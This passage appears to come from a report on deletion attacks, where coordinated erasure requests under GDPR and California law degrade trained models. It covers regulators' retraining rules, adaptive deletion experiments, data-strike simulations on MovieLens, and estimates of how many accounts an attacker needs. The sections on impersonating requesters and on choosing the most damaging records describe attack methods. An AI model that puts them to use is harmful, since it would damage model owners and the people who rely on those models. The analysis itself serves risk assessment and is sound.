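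California also lets people authorise an agent to file for them, though a business may ask for proof of signed permission. An organiser could therefore submit many people's requests, but only with their agreement. Impersonating them might avoid the need for agreement. In *Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure* (2016), about 20 percent of website owners sent personal data to an e-mail address other than the registered one. These owners might also delete data for an impostor, although the finding is ten years old and concerns requests for copies of data, not deletion.

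### Whether the model has to change

In *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), France's data protection regulator, CNIL, says that a model's owner who still has the training data should consider retraining the model unless the burden would be disproportionate. Whether it is disproportionate depends mainly on how sensitive the data are and what harm their disclosure could do, so a contributor of mushroom pictures would have a weak case for retraining.

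A later version, CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, says that owners may take disproportionate complexity and cost into account. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* says that if retraining is disproportionate, owners must filter the model's outputs instead. A filter can stop a model from revealing someone's address, but it does not change the parameters, so a deletion attack would have no effect.

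CNIL also allows owners to retrain periodically and handle many requests at once. The normal deadline is one month, and owners can extend it by two months. Batching requests gives an attacker fewer chances to adjust them to the latest model. Cianfarani and Cohen measured how much such adjustment can matter. They trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000, and retrained after each batch. Accuracy ended at 83.2 percent with random deletions, 81.6 percent with deletions ranked once by approximate Shapley value, and 62.7 percent when they recomputed the ranking after every batch.

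However, they also prove that if the owner retrains from scratch, the best possible attacker who knows the whole training set gains nothing from watching the updates, because that attacker can work out the effect of every forget set in advance. Periodic retraining therefore mainly hinders requesters who know little beyond their own data and the published model. Cianfarani and Cohen construct an example in which such requesters raise the expected damage by about 6 percent by adapting to updates.

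Regulators can go further when an owner had no right to use the data. According to Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), a law firm's summary of an EDPB opinion, they can order the owner to erase certain people's data, the whole dataset or the model itself. Any such order must be proportionate. Slides by the EDPB (2025) add that unlawful training can make it unlawful to deploy the model later, unless the owner has properly anonymised it. An attacker who willingly contributed the data would find it harder to invoke these powers.

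For generative AI, the most recent EU text is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft released for public consultation in July. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) notes that the draft acknowledges how hard it is to remove what a model has learned. In 2024, California amended its definition of personal information to include AI systems that can output such information. The amendment brings some models within the law's reach but does not require owners to retrain them after every deletion.

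Some requests do not even remove the data from the owner's records. The EDPB found organisations that closed a person's account and considered the request fulfilled, but kept the data in internal systems.

### How many people ask, and who they are

For the same report, regulators contacted 7,943 organisations about erasure and received 764 answers. Most respondents had received no requests in the previous two years, and about 70 percent received fewer than ten a year. More than half were public bodies, so consumer companies probably receive more than these figures suggest. The counts cover all erasure requests, whether or not anyone had trained a model on the data.

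Requests are much more common where filing is easy. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) reports that over 325,000 people had used the DROP platform by July, when the platform covered more than 600 brokers. MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026) reports that registrations had passed 500,000 by August 25, or about 1.3 percent of the state's population. A broker with one record on every Californian could lose as large a share of its data as many of the attacks delete, though no single attacker would have chosen the records.

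Little is known about how often different groups request deletion. The EDPB found that customers ask relatively often, and that job applicants, employees and people dealing with public services ask less. Seven national regulators also reported that vulnerable people and their parents or guardians filed a disproportionate share of requests. These categories don't distinguish people by sex, race or income. *Delete My Account* (2023) found no research on how use of the right varies with these characteristics. It speculates that marginalised people might ask more often to protect themselves, or that wealthy people might because they know their rights better. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) assumed different rates for privileged and unprivileged groups.

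A survey in *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy* (2020) found that people with household incomes above $70,000 worried more about their deleted social media posts, with no significant difference by sex, age or education. Such worry doesn't reliably show how often people request deletion, so the unequal deletion rates in the fairness experiments are possible scenarios, not estimates.

### Data strikes

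In a data strike, users withhold or delete their data together to pressure a company. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a film recommender. Their main dataset, MovieLens-1M, holds about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. Strikers deleted all their ratings but kept using the service as guests, who see films ranked by average rating, while boycotters deleted their ratings and left. Vincent and colleagues then trained the recommender on the remaining ratings.

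They measured quality by surfaced hits. If a user gave four or five stars to n films in the test data, the recommender picks the n test films it ranks highest for that user. Surfaced hits are the share of well-liked films that it picks, over all users. The full system scored 77.4 percent, and ranking films by average rating scored 76.0 percent, so personalisation added only 1.4 points. A strike by a random 30 percent of users lowered the score to 76.7 percent, which removed half of that benefit. A boycott of the same size lowered it to 53.9 percent, but almost all of the drop came from counting the boycotters' own hits as lost.

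Strikers suffer much of the damage themselves, because the system no longer has data on their tastes. A hidden attacker cares about the effect on other people, which was smaller. The 30 percent strike removed a quarter of the benefit of personalisation for users who did not strike, or about 0.4 points. On a dataset with 20 times as many ratings, a 30 percent strike involved 41,400 users and removed 4.2 percent of the benefit for everyone else, or roughly 0.1 points. Redundancy in the larger dataset limits the damage, just as it protects large image datasets against attacks on overall accuracy.

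For strikes by one group, Vincent and colleagues had half of the group strike and compared the other half with users outside the group. The table shows the percentage fall in surfaced hits. The share of ratings deleted is estimated as half of the group's total.

| Group | Ratings deleted | Fall for the rest of the group | Fall for other non-strikers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 38% | 0.71% | 0.64% |
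| Women | 12% | 0.38% | 0.09% |
| Most active tenth of users | 19% | 0.76% | 0.45% |
| Horror fans | 2.4% | 0.24% | 0.03% |
| Under 18 | 1.4% | 0.27% | 0.03% |

For each percent of the ratings deleted, the strike by under-18s hurt similar users about six times as much as the strike by women did. Vincent and colleagues also compared each group's strike with a random one that deleted the same number of ratings. For 34 of 50 groups, the group's strike did more harm to non-strikers overall. The ratio of its harm to that of the random strike ranged from 0.52 for retired users to 1.84 for the most active ones. All these changes are tiny, and a strike by artists improved recommendations for other artists.

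Deletions by a hidden attacker should also harm users similar to those whose data is removed, because this harm does not depend on the motive for deleting. A hidden attack is less likely to reach the same scale as a strike. Vincent and colleagues consider a 30 percent strike realistic because 28 to 35 percent of consumers in surveys had boycotted a product or deliberately bought one for political reasons. But those people did not all join the same campaign, and a hidden attacker cannot recruit in public. An attacker could, however, pick the most damaging records to delete, while strikers in the simulation deleted everything they had.

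*Data Leverage* (2020) notes that data strikes work only to the extent that regulation can make companies retrain or delete their models. Vincent argues in *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026) that larger training sets have made it harder for a small group to damage a model's general abilities, but that a few experts may still control scarce data in a specialised field.

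Websites' refusals to let AI developers collect their pages fit this argument. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters with and without the pages that sites had put off limits by January 2025. Leaving out those pages had almost no effect on general knowledge, but excluding major publishers lowered performance in biomedicine. This shows that a model's performance in one field can depend on a few owners' pages, although the publishers were not trying to harm a model and their refusals apply before training.

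### What a budget means in accounts

If each person holds one record, controlling 1 percent of a dataset takes 1 percent of the people in it. When contributions are uneven, a much smaller group of the most active people is enough. In MovieLens-1M, the most active tenth of users supplied 381,407 ratings, or about 631 each, compared with 166 for the average user.

| Dataset | Records in 1 percent | Records per account | Accounts needed |
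|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom app, one picture per member | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Mushroom app, members with 60 pictures each | 500 | 60 | 9 |
| MovieLens-1M, average users | 10,002 | 166 | 61 |
| MovieLens-1M, users from the most active tenth | 10,002 | 631 | 16 |
| 400 million images, one per person | 4,000,000 | 1 | 4,000,000 |

These numbers are enough only if the attacker deletes everything the accounts hold. To choose, from a pool of 10 percent, the 1 percent whose deletion does the most harm, the attacker needs ten times as many accounts. An attack on one prediction may require deleting particular records. Suppose these are 40 pictures that belong to 40 different people. An attacker who recruits members at random would need to recruit about 98 percent of all members to have an even chance of reaching all 40.

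Most organisations would notice this many requests. Five hundred is more than 50 times the number that 70 percent of organisations in the EDPB survey receive in a year, and even 16 would be unusual for them. A service that receives thousands of requests would be less likely to notice. Open campaigns against large companies need far more people. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike?* estimated that a 30 percent strike at Netflix would involve about 55 million subscribers.

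### Real cases

Cianfarani and Cohen warn that coordinated deletion requests could cause harm, but name no case where this has happened. The attack experiments described earlier used research datasets, and the data strikes were simulations. It is unknown whether anyone has used deletion requests to damage a working model.

An attack could easily go unnoticed. People who withdraw consent do not have to explain why, and an owner who saw the model get slightly worse on one species might blame chance. If the owner never updated the model, the attack would fail without leaving any sign. CNIL says organisations may refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, but 500 people who each ask once would look like ordinary users.

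Known campaigns have stated their aims openly. In his 2026 guide, Vincent mentions QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI whose organisers claimed 1.5 million participants. Its supporters were leaving a product rather than selecting training records to remove. In California, data brokers must report how many deletion requests they receive, process and deny, and the figures appear in a public registry, according to Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. A sudden rise at one broker might point to a coordinated campaign, but the totals alone could not show whether it was meant to harm a model.
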